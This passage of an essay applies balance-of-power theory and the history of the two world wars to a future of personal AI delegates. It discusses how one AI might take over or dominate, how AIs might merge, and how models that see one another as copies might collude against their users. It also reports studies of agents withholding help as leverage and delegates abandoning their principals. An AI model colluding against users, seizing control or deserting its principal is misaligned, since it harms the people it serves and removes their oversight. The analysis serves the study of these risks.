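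It is unclear whether delegates would share this preference. A delegate that pursues only its principal's interests has no reason to volunteer for the pleasure of helping, so it might behave more as the theory predicts. Principals who like to help could tell their delegates to volunteer, and in a population of billions even a small minority would be enough to publish a fix. But defeating a coalition of a million delegates would probably require many participants, and Bergstrom and colleagues expect too few volunteers in such cases.

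### Giving one ally the job

Delegates could avoid the volunteer's dilemma by deciding in advance who has to act. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) tested something similar in *Aligning AI Teams*, using teams of Anthropic's Claude models. In one task, a manager and eight programmers, all copies of the same model, built software to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The agents were told to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient, but it was impossible to do both.

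With the most capable model, Mythos Preview, the teams' software had a sepsis detection rate about 59 percentage points lower than that of software written by a single agent. With two less capable models, the gap was five points or less. Agents in teams tested the whole system less often and were less likely to fix harmful results when they found them. In a statistical analysis, these differences accounted for 84% of the gap between single agents and teams.

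Telling every programmer that it was personally responsible for safety did not reliably help, and neither did having the agents review one another's work. Putting one programmer in charge of safety, with authority to change any part of the system, raised the share of cases caught by about 26 percentage points on average. This worked most reliably alongside a written safety specification. Diffusion of responsibility explained less of the gap in a second task, building a news recommender. The agents shared a goal and had a manager who could appoint someone, so the results apply more directly to delegates within an alliance than to rivals.

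Naumov and Tao (2025) study the problem formally in *Diffusion of Responsibility in Collective Decision Making*. They count an agent as responsible for an outcome if it could have prevented that outcome whatever the others did, and they call responsibility diffuse if more than one agent is responsible. One remedy is to let a single agent, which they call a dictator, decide alone. A balance of power is supposed to prevent a permanent dictator over matters of war, but allies might accept one for a single decision, such as whether to answer a particular attack, especially if the role rotated.

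For example, A's allies could publish a list of who must respond first, second and third. If each fails to act 5% of the time, independently of the others, all three fail only once in 8,000 attacks, compared with a 10% failure rate for a large group in the volunteer's dilemma.

The list could also keep a war small by allowing only the ally on duty to fight, while the others just send backups and software fixes. Each participant could then bring in at most one ally, so R from alliances could not exceed 1. But with three allies on every list, R would be 1 − 1/8,000, and the average chain would have 8,000 participants. Making help more reliable makes the war larger, unless the allies also agree that a delegate on duty can't call on its own list, which would end the chain with the first ally to respond.

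A single responder could restore A's systems or repel another ordinary delegate, but it couldn't stop a coalition of a million. The allies would have to send more responders to larger attacks, which would give A a reason to exaggerate the size of an attack. They would also need a way to make the ally on duty respond. Without an enforcer, the simplest penalty is probably to remove a delegate that fails to respond from the scheme, so that the others don't have to defend it when it is attacked.

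## Whether billions of delegates would gather into a few blocs

Delegates responding individually can't stop a coalition of a million. Anyone who fears such a coalition will want one of similar size on their own side, and if most delegates reason this way, eight billion of them could end up in a handful of blocs. Theories about great powers would then apply much more directly.

### What could count as a pole

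A pole has to be strong and act as one. A single agent running many copies of itself could act as one quite easily, but it would need an enormous amount of hardware to be strong enough. Suppose eight billion ordinary delegates have one unit of computing power each. By the Stimson Center's rule of thumb, two giant agents would need half of all power between them, or four billion units each, to make the order bipolar.

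A group could become a pole even if each of its members stayed weak:

| Possible pole | What could make it act as one | What could split it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Delegates that run the same model | They reason alike, so they may reach the same decision without exchanging a message | Their principals give them different instructions |
| Customers of one AI company | The company can change or cut off every agent | Customers switch to a competitor |
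| Users of one data centre | The owner can turn off the machines, and a break-in endangers everyone there | Delegates move, or keep backups elsewhere |
| Citizens of one state | The state can pass laws and seize hardware on its territory | Citizens disagree, or rent hardware abroad |

The company, the data centre's owner and the state could each command delegates that had never agreed to an alliance. If three companies each had about 30% of all delegates as customers and took control of them in a crisis, three poles would form within a day. The delegates would no longer be free to leave, but the three companies would still have no authority above them. This is probably the easiest route to a few poles, because it doesn't require billions of delegates to agree on anything.

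Delegates could also build a bloc from below. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein describes how AI systems might gradually learn to act together. They could start with strikes against their employers, then pool money for research that benefits them all, and later vote online on joint decisions. Eventually they might pay for a police force that protects members from attack and collects taxes. Goldstein is writing about AIs that come to rival human states, but delegates that want protection from one another could take the same steps. A protection scheme that can tax its members can also punish them for deserting, which an ordinary alliance can't easily do.

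### Coalitions against a leader

Millidge thinks a balance among several AIs is more likely than rule by one. He argues that for an AI to get so far ahead that no coalition could stop it, it would have to double its capability in much less time than its closest rival needs to catch up. He doubts this will happen, because training a successor takes months and adding chips and electricity is also slow.

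Whether followers can together outweigh a leader depends heavily on how fast capability doubles. If everyone improves at the same rate, a leader with a head start L and a doubling time T is 2^(L/T) times as strong as each follower. With a lead of three months and a doubling time of six months, the leader is only 1.4 times as strong, so any two followers together outweigh it. If capability doubles every week, the same lead makes it as strong as about 8,200 followers. A leader 33 doublings ahead would outweigh eight billion. To offset a thousand times as many opponents, a leader needs a lead only about ten doublings longer, even if all the opponents join and their strengths add up.

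If no AI gets that far ahead, Millidge expects the others to combine against the strongest. He compares them to human players of multiplayer strategy games like *Civilization*. A player with more land can support more science and soldiers and so take still more land, but the others see this coming and ally against the leader. According to Millidge, their alliances shift at first and then usually settle into two camps of nearly equal strength, which fight each other for the rest of the game. So his argument against a single ruler also implies two hostile camps, which Wayman's theory associates with frequent, large wars when power is dispersed.

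Millidge acknowledges that players balance against a leader more readily than historical states did, because they can communicate instantly and mostly care about winning. Delegates would communicate almost as easily, but many principals would care more about their own income or privacy than about anyone's relative power, and would see little reason to pay for a campaign against a distant leader. Millidge also suggests that AIs might escape the stalemate by agreeing to share resources in proportion to their strength.

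### When attacking everyone is a bad bet

*The Polarity Problem*, which Goldstein wrote with the philosopher Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini, also concludes that having more AIs makes a single ruler less likely. But its model contains no coalitions, and an attacker holds back mainly because its attack might fail.

In the simplest version, there are two AIs. The leader's attack succeeds if

attack time < lag time + defence time

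where the lag is how far the second AI is behind the first. If the lag is months and attacks take days, the leader will nearly always win. In one example of this kind, Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein put the chance that a single AI ends up in control at 92% or more. Their basic model therefore favours one ruler, and the case for many depends on what they add to it.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein first let the leader decide whether an attack is worth the risk. If it values victory at 100, peace at 50 and a failed attack at 40, it will attack when its chance of success is above one in six. If retaliation reduces the value of a failed attack to zero, the leader needs a chance above one half. They expect the penalty for failure to grow with the number of AIs, because more of them could refuse to trade with a failed attacker. Such a boycott works only if the others can identify the attacker.

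Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein argue that an AI that doesn't know whether it is ahead should also be less willing to attack. Someone further ahead might destroy it while it was preparing, so it should build a defence first. This conclusion depends on their assumption that a completed defence stops every attack. A had no such defence when it expected B to break in that night, and its uncertainty led it to strike first. So uncertainty about who is ahead could make delegates either less or more likely to attack, depending on how well defences work.

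Larger numbers make it harder for one AI to rule alone, because it has to defeat every rival. If it has an independent 99% chance against each, it has about a 90% chance of defeating ten rivals but only a 0.004% chance of defeating 1,000. But if eight billion delegates each run one of three models, and a flaw in a model exposes every copy, the attacker has to succeed only three times, and its chance is 97%. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein recommend more variety among AIs, and for delegates variety would matter much more than numbers. An attacker also doesn't need to defeat everyone to dominate, and they note that partial victories might be worth a lot.

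The lag between delegates could be close to zero if a company releases the same model to everyone on the same day. The outcome then depends on whether attack or defence is faster. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein cite research suggesting that attackers have the advantage when both sides invest little in computer security, but that defenders may gain it as investment rises. If a program has 100 flaws, and an attacker and a defender each find one at random, there is a 1% chance that the defender has fixed the one the attacker will use. The chance rises to 99% if the defender finds 99 of them.

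Shared software has an advantage here, because a fix that one delegate finds can protect every copy. If a million delegates pooled their fixes, each would be much better defended than it would be alone. This gives delegates a reason to join a large bloc even if nobody is threatening to take over, and to prefer one whose members use the same software they do.

### Merging instead of balancing

A balance of power requires separate rivals, but Dai (2008), in *trade or merge?*, suggested that AIs might prefer to merge. He compared them to two corporations that can either trade or merge. If they trade, they have to bargain and enforce contracts, and they miss some good deals because each knows things the other doesn't. Merging avoids some of these problems but raises agency costs, the losses from people inside an organisation pursuing their own interests. Dai thought merging might be much more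 attractive to AIs than to corporations, since AIs could create a third AI to pursue their combined goals.

In the simplest version, the new AI would maximise

wU_A + (1 − w)U_B

where U_A and U_B measure how well it satisfies each original AI's goals, and w is the weight they agree to give to A's.

Suppose A would win a war against B four times out of five. They could avoid the damage of war by drawing lots with the same odds. But if A lost the draw, it could still start the war, and B would have only a one in 25 chance of winning both. A merged AI with w = 0.8 removes this problem, because neither side is left to break the agreement. The two could build it in a place they both monitor and transfer their resources in small steps, so that neither would lose much if the other cheated.

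Two AIs that merged would no longer waste resources guarding against each other, which would give them an advantage over rivals that still did. Those rivals might then have to merge as well, until only one agent or coalition was left.

Easy coordination would also help the opponents of a dominant coalition. A coalition of 51% that planned to seize everything from the other 49% could nearly double its members' holdings. But the 49% would need to win over only slightly more than 1% of all delegates to become the majority, and could offer them very generous terms. The dominant coalition would last only if its members couldn't desert. The argument is therefore much stronger for a literal, irreversible merger than for a coalition that delegates can leave.

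A merger also requires each side to verify what the other wants, and today nobody can reliably read an AI agent's goals from its neural network. Agents also don't always cooperate when it is easy. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) analysed 8,807 private thoughts that language-model agents wrote during a task where they lost nothing by helping one another. Some models performed badly because they deliberately withheld help or used it as leverage, and others because they were not competent enough.

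Personal delegates face a further obstacle to merging because their goals come from their principals. In a merger of all eight billion with equal weights, each person's interests would count for one eight-billionth of the total. The merged agent would sacrifice those interests whenever doing so helped others even slightly more, and few people would knowingly give up a personal advocate for that. If the weights reflected who would win a war, people with weak delegates would get very little. Either way, the merged agent would settle disputes and enforce its decisions, much as a government does, so anarchy would end.

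### A balance that leaves people out

Some writers on AI safety accept that AIs might maintain a balance of power but doubt that people would benefit. They compare AIs to the European colonial powers, which fought one another for centuries and yet divided up most of Africa with little fighting among themselves. In 1900, Britain, Germany, Russia, Japan and four other powers sent troops to China to put down the Boxer uprising. Russia and Japan were at war within four years, and Britain and Germany within 14. A people that relied for protection on rivalry among these powers, or on the laws the powers applied to one another, would usually have been disappointed.

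Rivalry between strong states has sometimes protected weak ones. Siam, now Thailand, lost territory to both Britain and France but remained independent, partly because they wanted a buffer between their colonies. People whose delegates did all their work and fighting for them might have nothing comparable to offer stronger powers.

The colonial analogy is weakest on loyalty. European governments never worked for the people they colonised, whereas a delegate is supposed to work for its principal. As long as delegates stay loyal, a deal among them is also a deal among people, though it may be a bad one for those with weak delegates. The colonial outcome requires many delegates to stop serving their principals, either because their makers failed to align them or because competition changed them.

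Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein consider the first possibility, supposing that each advanced AI has a 10% chance of sharing humanity's values. If a single AI takes control, humanity has a 10% chance of a good outcome, but in a large population about a tenth of the AIs would share our values. They tentatively prefer the large population, partly because a weak humanity might still have influence as a member of a coalition. The colonial analogy directly challenges this hope, since the other 90% could settle their differences at our expense. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein also concede that people might become casualties of long wars between AIs.

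Millidge worries about competition, because AIs that spend some of their resources on people may grow more slowly than those that spend everything on growth. If two delegates start with equal resources, and one doubles them every year while the other grows by 90% because it spends a tenth of its gains on its principal, the second will have 36% as much as the first after 20 years. A bloc could remove this disadvantage among its own members by requiring them to spend the same share on their principals, but it would still have to compete with blocs that had no such rule.

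### What shared models do to a bloc

Delegates that run the same model may find it easier to trust one another. Consider a prisoner's dilemma in which two delegates get 2 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect, while a delegate that defects alone gets 3 and leaves the other with 0. If the other's choice is independent, defecting always pays more. But suppose A thinks there is a chance b that the other delegate would make the same switch as A. Abandoning mutual cooperation is then worth

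b × 1 + (1 − b) × 3 = 3 − 2b

which is less than 2 if b is above one half. This reasoning is controversial, because A's choice doesn't cause the other delegate's choice. Causal decision theory holds that A should ignore the correlation, while evidential decision theory holds that A should take it into account.

Many language models take their similarity to the other player into account. Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, told nine models how similar they were to the other player in a prisoner's dilemma. Six always defected when the score was 0% and always cooperated when it was 100%, and most of the change had occurred by 60% to 80%. GPT 5.4 mini defected at every level. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most often at 80% similarity and not at all at 100%. The models' written reasoning mostly referred to their own payoffs and rarely to the common good, so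 they seem to have cooperated out of self-interest.

This kind of reasoning could help hold a large bloc together. A delegate in a bloc of a million has little reason to stay if it thinks its choice is independent of the others', but if it expects them all to choose as it does, it will expect the bloc to dissolve if it leaves. However, Kundu and colleagues found that similarity produced much less cooperation with more than two players. Their general mathematical guarantee also weakens as the group grows. With n players and a similarity of b, the outcome can fall short of the best shared one by up to 1 − b^(n−1) of the range of possible payoffs. If b is 99%, that is 1% for two players but 63% for 100.

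Believing that the other player is a copy doesn't always increase cooperation. In *The AI in the Mirror*, Long and Teplica (2025) had pairs of models play 20 rounds of a game in which each could put up to ten points into a shared pot. They falsely told some models that they were playing against themselves. When both players were told to serve the common good, all four models contributed less on average if they believed they were playing themselves. But when Claude Sonnet 4 was told to put itself first and GPT-4o was told to serve the common good, Claude contributed nearly four points more per round if it believed it was playing itself. After Long and Teplica reworded the instructions and stopped repeating the opponent's name every round, most of the differences were under one point.

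The correlation that might hold a bloc together could also make it more dangerous. Suppose a false rumour gives each of a million delegates a 1% chance of attacking a rival bloc. If they decide independently, about 10,000 will attack, give or take a few hundred, and the rival can plan for an attack of that size. If they all decide alike, there is a 99% chance that nobody attacks and a 1% chance that all of them do. The average number of attackers is the same, but a defence that can handle 10,000 attackers may be useless against a million.

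Rival blocs might also run the same model. Members of opposing blocs could then come to trust each other, which would reduce the risk of war but also weaken the balance of power. Zuckerberg wants agents to check one another, but an agent that sees its rival as a copy of itself may prefer to collude. Kundu and colleagues warn that similar agents might collude against their users.

An outsider could exploit the same trust by pretending to be similar, so a bloc that admits members because they seem familiar would be easy to infiltrate. When Kundu and colleagues based the similarity score on coin tosses or die rolls, only two of the five models tested recognised that it was meaningless, and even those two sometimes cooperated when the score was 100%. Models that judged similarity for themselves gave one another high scores, including on a set of difficult questions where their answers often differed.

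### When a principal's interests break a bloc

Two delegates can run the same model and still pursue different goals. Kundu and colleagues point out that agents are exact copies only if they have the same instructions as well as the same underlying model, and delegates with different principals will have different instructions. Sharing a model may matter less when delegates dispute which principal gets the money.

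Suppose delegate A has a 2% chance each year of a ruinous attack outside its bloc and a 0.5% chance inside, and such an attack would lose its principal 1,000. Membership is then worth 15 a year to her. If A lends the bloc computing power worth 5 a year, she gains 10 a year from A's membership. Suppose the bloc then goes to war with a group that includes her best customers, and taking part would lose her 100. If A can desert and rejoin a year later, deserting would lose her only 10. A delegate loyal to its principal will therefore desert unless the bloc can exclude deserters for more than ten years or punish them in some other way.

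A bloc of loyal delegates should therefore hold together fairly well in peacetime and in wars that threaten all its members. It would tend to break up in wars that only some members had a reason to fight. Those who left might restrain the rest, which is one advantage of blocs that are easy to leave. A company or state that could override its delegates' principals could keep the delegates in the war, but they would then be fighting for it rather than for their principals.

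Principals would also belong to several potential blocs at once. An agent's owner might live in one country, get the agent from a company in another and rent computing power in a third. A conflict between the first two countries would divide the company's customers and force the agent to choose between its owner's government and the company that can change its software.

Changes in relative strength could break a bloc even without an outside war. Goldstein argues that rivals find it hard to keep a peaceful bargain when one of them is growing quickly, because both know that the growing one will want new terms later. Allies could face the same problem. Suppose two equally strong groups of delegates share their bloc's gains equally, and one is about to double its computing power. That group will soon hold two thirds of the bloc's strength and can't credibly promise not to demand a larger share.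 The other group has a reason to leave now, or even to attack while the two are still equal. For conflicts between AIs and humanity, Goldstein proposes limits on the growth of AI capabilities. A bloc could also limit its members' computing power, but it would need to detect hardware that a member had rented in secret.

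## What the two world wars show about chain-ganging and buck-passing

If delegates gathered into a few blocs, they would more closely resemble Europe before the two world wars, when a handful of great powers dealt with one another under anarchy. In the summer of 1914, five of them went to war within about a week, partly to support their allies. In 1938 and 1939, Britain, France and the Soviet Union each hoped someone else would bear most of the burden of stopping Germany. Christensen and Snyder developed their theory to explain this contrast, but scholars still dispute what happened in 1914.

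### The July crisis

On 28 June 1914 a Bosnian Serb killed the heir to the Austro-Hungarian throne in Sarajevo. Austria-Hungary wanted to punish Serbia, but first asked whether its ally Germany would help. On 5 July the German chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, promised to support whatever Austria-Hungary decided to do. This became known as the "blank cheque".

According to *Germany's Blank Cheque to Austria-Hungary* (Mulligan, 2015), German leaders expected Austria-Hungary to attack Serbia immediately and present Europe with a finished war. They thought Russia was not ready to risk a general war, and that the tsar would not defend a state suspected of sheltering an archduke's killers. These assumptions were wrong. Bethmann Hollweg knew a European war was possible and would rather have it in 1914 than several years later, but on 5 July he did not think it likely.

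Austria-Hungary waited 18 days before giving Serbia ten demands on 23 July, with two days to answer. Serbia accepted nine of them, according to Seneca Learning's *The July Crisis*, but Austria-Hungary declared war on 28 July.

The French president, Raymond Poincaré, visited St Petersburg from 20 to 23 July. The Western Front Association's *The July crisis, 1914* recounts that he warned the Austro-Hungarian ambassador there that Serbia had a friend in Russia and that Russia had an ally in France. Russia began military preparations the day after the ultimatum and ordered full mobilisation on 30 July. By then Bethmann Hollweg and the German emperor were trying, without success, to qualify their promise to Austria-Hungary.

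Germany declared war on Russia on 1 August and on France on 3 August. When its army entered Belgium on 4 August, Britain declared war on Germany.

Treaties explain only some of these decisions. No treaty obliged Russia to defend Serbia or Britain to fight for France. Zagare and Kilgour recount that Edward Grey, the British foreign secretary, wrote in 1912 that Britain would neither bind itself to join France against Germany nor promise Germany to stay out. Italy had a treaty with Germany and Austria-Hungary but stayed neutral because they had started the war.

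### The Schlieffen Plan

A war over Serbia spread to Belgium and France largely because of how Germany planned to fight. Under the Schlieffen Plan, Germany would defeat France quickly and then turn on Russia.

Schlieffen's mentor, the elder Moltke, had earlier planned to support Austria-Hungary with a limited attack on Russia while German troops in the west stayed behind strong defences. If France did not attack those defences, the war might have stayed in the east. But Schlieffen thought France would overrun them as soon as most of the German army had left, so he wanted to defeat France first.

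He knew that modern firepower helped soldiers in trenches, but he thought his army could go around the trenches. He also thought railways would let it beat its enemies one at a time, because Russia needed so long to mobilise.

Christensen and Snyder argue that Schlieffen and his successors greatly overestimated how well France could attack and somewhat overestimated how well Germany could. As a result, their war plan did not allow Germany to fight Russia without attacking France. The plan also left few German troops facing Russia at the start of a war, so Germany depended more on Austria-Hungary's army and had to take greater risks to keep its ally strong.

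France was willing to fight for Russia, but under this plan its willingness hardly mattered. Something similar could happen among delegates. If A thinks it can defeat B and B's ally E only one at a time, it may break into E's servers first. E would then be in the war before deciding whether to help B, and careful wording in their pledge would not have prevented this.

### Why France feared abandonment

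French leaders had once been much less willing to fight for Russia. They gave it very little support in 1909, when Russia confronted Austria-Hungary over Bosnia. Russia was similarly lukewarm about supporting France in 1911, when France and Germany clashed over Morocco. That crisis convinced French leaders that war with Germany was close to inevitable and that they had to tighten the alliance.

In November 1912, Austria-Hungary mobilised part of its army to limit Serbia's gains from a war in the Balkans. The Russians reacted cautiously, partly because they believed Germany was restraining Austria-Hungary and partly because their own military supplies were very low. Poincaré told the Russian ambassador that France would fight if Russia did. The French defence minister even scolded the Russian military attaché for his government's weak response.

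A calculation with made-up numbers shows why France wanted to encourage a cautious ally. Suppose France would lose 40 in a war fought alongside Russia and 100 in a war fought alone. If it backs Russia in the Balkans and this leads to war, it loses 40. If it holds back and Russia later deserts it, its expected loss is 100 times the chance that Germany attacks. Holding back is better only if that chance is below 40%, and French leaders thought it was much higher. Some of them wanted any war to begin in the Balkans, because then Russia would certainly take part.

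French officers also expected the war to be very short. In 1910 the French attaché in Berlin predicted that the first battles would probably decide the campaign within 20 or 30 days of mobilisation. Russian help would be useless after that, so France pressed Russia to attack early and offered to pay for the railways this required.

Christensen and Snyder say that France's new attitude came mainly from the belief that war was coming, and partly from faith in attack. This fits poorly with their claim that beliefs about attack and defence are enough to explain the difference between 1914 and the late 1930s.

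Russia's behaviour fits their theory better. In 1910 its general staff expected Germany to aim its main attack at Russia if war broke out over the Balkans, but still resisted a closer commitment to France. A few years later, Russian planners expected Germany to attack France first. They could have waited, but decided against it because they feared that France would collapse quickly and leave Germany free to turn east. This counts against the simpler explanation that states join alliances when they expect to be attacked next and pass the buck when they expect someone else to be.

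In August 1914, Russia invaded East Prussia before it had finished mobilising. Germany moved two army corps east, which may have helped France slightly at the battle of the Marne. The Germans then surrounded and destroyed a Russian army of 100,000 men at Tannenberg.

The Channel and a large fleet protected Britain, so it could safely wait. It initially committed only about four divisions and left most of the fighting on land to France and Russia. It changed this policy only in 1916, when both allies seemed close to exhaustion.

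### Passing the buck in 1938 and 1939

Hitler attacked isolated opponents one at a time, and each conquest helped him prepare for the next. By 1941, 40% of Germany's steel came from outside its 1937 borders.

In September 1938 he was ready to attack Czechoslovakia, an ally of France. At a conference in Munich, Britain and France let him take the Czech borderlands. A year later they declared war over Poland, although their military position had become much worse:

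| | September 1938 | September 1939 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bunkers in Germany's western fortifications | 517 | 11,283 |
| German divisions available in the west | 8 | 35 |
| Czechoslovak divisions available to fight Germany | 34 | None |
| British policy | No help for Czechoslovakia | A guarantee to Poland and a larger army |
| French decision | No war | War |

Christensen and Snyder attribute the French reversal to the change in British policy. French leaders thought they would lose a long war against Germany alone but could win a defensive one with Britain's full support. They therefore passed up a good opportunity to fight when they would have been alone, and later went to war under bad conditions because Britain was willing to share the burden.

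The two allies kept trying to shift that burden onto each other. France had built the Maginot Line, a chain of fortifications along its border with Germany, but chose not to extend it to the sea. The gap at Belgium gave Britain a reason to send an army, whereas a finished line might have encouraged it to stay at home. Leslie Hore-Belisha, Britain's war minister, saw this and proposed announcing that no British army would come under any circumstances, so that France would have to finish the line. Most British leaders disagreed because they wanted French help to keep German bombers out of the Low Countries.

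Stalin hoped that Germany and the western powers would exhaust each other. During the Munich crisis, he offered to help Czechoslovakia if France did too. But neutral Poland lay between the German and Soviet armies, so France would have done most of the fighting. Stalin expected France and Britain to hold out for a long time. When France collapsed in 1940, he asked his colleagues whether the French and British could not have put up any resistance at all.

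Christensen and Snyder argue against the common view that distrust between communists and capitalists prevented an alliance. They point out that republican France had allied with autocratic Russia before 1914 despite a similar ideological divide. Stalin also did not act after Germany and the Soviet Union gained a common border by dividing Poland in September 1939, which weakens the explanation that the lack of a border was to blame.

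### Wrong in both directions

In 1914 most leaders expected a quick decision, but the war in the west became a stalemate that lasted for years. In the late 1930s leaders expected another stalemate, but Germany defeated France in about six weeks. If leaders in 1914 had known how strong defence was, Russia could have waited to see whether France needed help. Christensen and Snyder think that if Stalin had known in 1939 how quickly Germany could conquer France, he would probably have attacked Germany while it was fighting France. That is plausible, but nobody can check it, and Stalin might instead have tried even harder to make a deal with Hitler.

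Some of these beliefs do look like excuses. In 1938 the French chief of staff, Maurice Gamelin, warned French politicians that an attack on Germany's western fortifications would be "a modernized Somme", referring to one of the bloodiest battles of the First World War. But he told the British prime minister, Neville Chamberlain, that a joint attack would surely succeed. The British military writer Basil Liddell Hart decided that Britain should not send a large army and only later developed his arguments that France could hold out without one.

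Stalin's faith in defence seems more genuine, since he had little reason to fake surprise in front of his colleagues after France fell. The Russian change of mind before 1914 is also fairly convincing, because it led to an offensive with heavy losses and was not an excuse to avoid attacking.

Faith in its own defences could even make a government bolder. Chamberlain gave way at Munich partly because he feared German bombing. He then moved spending from bombers to fighters, and by mid-1939 he thought an air attack on Britain would probably fail, which made it easier for him to guarantee Poland. Among delegates, C might likewise be more willing to help A if C had good backups of its own. So whether strong defence leads to buck-passing depends partly on whose defence is strong.

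### Did chain-ganging start the war?

In *Does Chain-Ganging Cause The Outbreak Of War?*, Tierney (2011) argues that the logic of chain-ganging is flawed and that chain-ganging did not cause war to break out in 1914. He draws on research into how allies restrain one another and on recent work about the origins of the First World War.

Much of what happened in July 1914 supports him. Germany promised Austria-Hungary its support more than three weeks before the war began, and Mulligan considers the promise vital to Austria-Hungary's decision to fight. That looks more like moral hazard than chain-ganging, in which a reluctant Germany would have had to follow Austria-Hungary into a war already under way.

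Germany also had a choice. Zagare and Kilgour point out that in 1913 it refused to back Austria-Hungary in a Balkan crisis, and Austria-Hungary gave way. The alliance was the same in 1914, so it can't by itself explain why Germany acted differently. But during the Bosnian crisis of 1908–09, German leaders felt they had to support Austria-Hungary because it might otherwise turn to Britain and France. Fear of losing an ally did influence them, but it didn't always determine what they did.

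In *Multipolarity, Perceptions, and the Tragedy of 1914*, Christensen and Snyder replied that Tierney had misread them. They said they were trying to explain why European wars spread across the continent, not why the wars began. They denied ever claiming that allies lose control of their decisions and end up in wars they did not choose.

This is mostly a fair description of their original article, which discusses how the war spread much more than how it began. But they also say that Germany's dependence on Austria-Hungary made a war in eastern Europe more likely, which is a claim about how wars begin.

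The outbreak of a war is hard to separate from its spread, because a state considering an attack has to consider who else will join. Austria-Hungary asked for German support before it attacked Serbia, and Germany agreed partly because it expected Russia to stay out. If either had expected the war that followed, Austria-Hungary might not have attacked.

Historians still disagree about whether Germany gave Austria-Hungary the blank cheque to turn a regional crisis into a European war or to keep the war in the Balkans. If German leaders wanted a general war, their alliance gave them an opportunity and did not trap them. If they wanted a local war, the Schlieffen Plan and the other powers' alliances explain much more of why it spread. Historians also dispute whether Poincaré gave Russia a blank cheque of his own.

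Tierney thinks the effect of an alliance depends on whether its members are hawks or doves. A dove might use an alliance to restrain its partner, while a hawk might use it to get help with a war it already wants. Christensen and Snyder reply that the factors in their original article can help assess this claim. For example, a cautious government might behave like a hawk if it believes that attack has the advantage, as Russia's did when it hurried into East Prussia.

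### Other ways the war spread

Alliances were only one of several things that brought countries into the First World War. Vasquez's *Contagion and War* examines the decisions of every state that joined, from Austria-Hungary in 1914 to the United States and Greece in 1917. It uses six models of contagion, listed in the next table. The table's examples and equivalents for delegates are illustrations that do not come from Vasquez.

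| Model | Possible example | Possible equivalent among delegates |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Alliances | Germany supports Austria-Hungary | C honours a pledge to A |
| Contiguity | Germany and France share a border | Two delegates share a data centre |
| Territorial rivalry | Italy wants Austro-Hungarian land and attacks in 1915 | Two principals compete for the same customers |
| Opportunity | Japan seizes a German-held port in China in 1914 | A delegate takes computing power from a distracted rival |
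| "Brute force" | Germany invades neutral Belgium | Attackers hijack a neutral delegate's machines |
| Economic dependence | German submarines threaten American trade with Britain | A delegate's main supplier comes under attack |

The political scientist Scott Wolford praises the book for also drawing attention to the collapse of the prewar political order and to dependence within empires. When Britain declared war, for instance, Canada, Australia and India were at war too. An AI company could similarly commit its customers' agents to a conflict.

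Wolford praises the book as an exercise in discovery, which identifies facts that future theories will have to explain. That description also implies a limit. With six models to choose from, almost any country's entry will fit at least one, and many will fit several. Italy's attack on Austria-Hungary, for example, fits both territorial rivalry and opportunity. The list of models therefore suggests possible causes but does not show how much each contributed.

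The relative size of these contributions would determine how far better pledges could limit a war among delegates. Suppose R is 1.2 and stricter pledges halve the number of delegates that join through alliances. R then falls below 1 only if alliances had accounted for more than a third of its original value. If most newcomers were victims of hijacking or rivals that saw an opportunity, even perfect treaties would not stop a giant war.

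Gartzke and Lupu argue in *Trading on Preconceptions* that the outbreak of war in 1914 was not a failure of economic interdependence. The western powers traded heavily with one another, but their eastern partners had much weaker economic reasons to avoid war. By strengthening their commitments to those partners, the western powers in effect let them decide whether everyone would fight. A delegate with many valuable trading partners could make the same mistake by giving a firm pledge to an ally with little to lose.

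### Two wars as evidence

Christensen and Snyder knew how both wars had begun when they designed their theory, so its success in explaining them is weak evidence for it. Someone who tossed a coin for each war to choose between chain-ganging and buck-passing would have had a one in four chance of getting both right.

The changes within each period are more informative than the contrast between the two wars. France and Russia tightened their alliance as they came to expect faster, more decisive battles, while Britain, which felt safer, committed itself less. But several other things changed at the same time, including the likelihood of war after the Moroccan crisis. The three countries were also reacting to one another, so they do not provide independent tests.

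A study of two wars also leaves out the crises that ended peacefully. Mulligan, in *First World War*, notes that the great powers had been at peace with one another for more than four decades, and asks why a general war did not break out much earlier if Europe was so militarised. Germany and Austria-Hungary were allies for 35 of those years. We can't tell from two wars how often such an alliance leads to disaster, let alone how often one between AI delegates would.

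The history of the two world wars disproves the claims that allies always drag one another into war or always hold one another back, since Germany restrained Austria-Hungary in 1913 and encouraged it in 1914.

Tierney's dispute with Christensen and Snyder also applies to A's attack on B. Unlike Austria-Hungary, A did not ask its allies first, but it may still have counted on their help. Suppose A thinks there is a 50% chance that B will attack and destroy it tonight. If A strikes first, its chance of survival is 40% alone and 80% if C and D join in. Waiting gives it a 50% chance, so it will strike only if it expects help. In that case, the alliance causes the war as well as spreading it. A will wait if C and D have credibly promised to help only the victim of an attack.

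If A is 90% sure that B will attack, however, waiting gives it only a 10% chance of survival, so it will strike even if it has to fight alone. A strict defensive pledge can keep C and D out of that war but can't prevent it. Better evidence about B's intentions might prevent it, and so might backups. If backups saved A from 60% of otherwise fatal defeats, whoever struck first, its chance of survival would be 64% if it waited and 76% if it struck alone. Striking would improve its chances by only 12 percentage points instead of 30, and the prospect of a boycott might be enough to make it wait.

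## What two centuries of war statistics show

Two world wars are too few cases to show how often alliances drag their members into war, or whether war is more common with many great powers than with two. Since the 1960s, political scientists have tried to answer these questions by counting the wars and alliances since the end of the Napoleonic Wars. Their answers differ widely, often because they count different things.

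### What researchers count

The most widely used data come from the Correlates of War project. J. David Singer founded it in 1963, shortly before he and Deutsch argued that an order with many powers is more stable. The project lists states, wars and alliances, and estimates each state's strength from its population, industry and armed forces. It usually counts a conflict between states as a war if at least 1,000 soldiers die in battle. A separate list covers militarised disputes, in which one state threatens, displays or uses force against another, whether or not a war follows.

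The ATOP alliance database records what each treaty obliged its members to do. *Measuring alliance reliability* (Storm, 2023) counts 265 alliances in it with a defence pledge that were formed between 1816 and 2003, 161 of them in 1945 or later.

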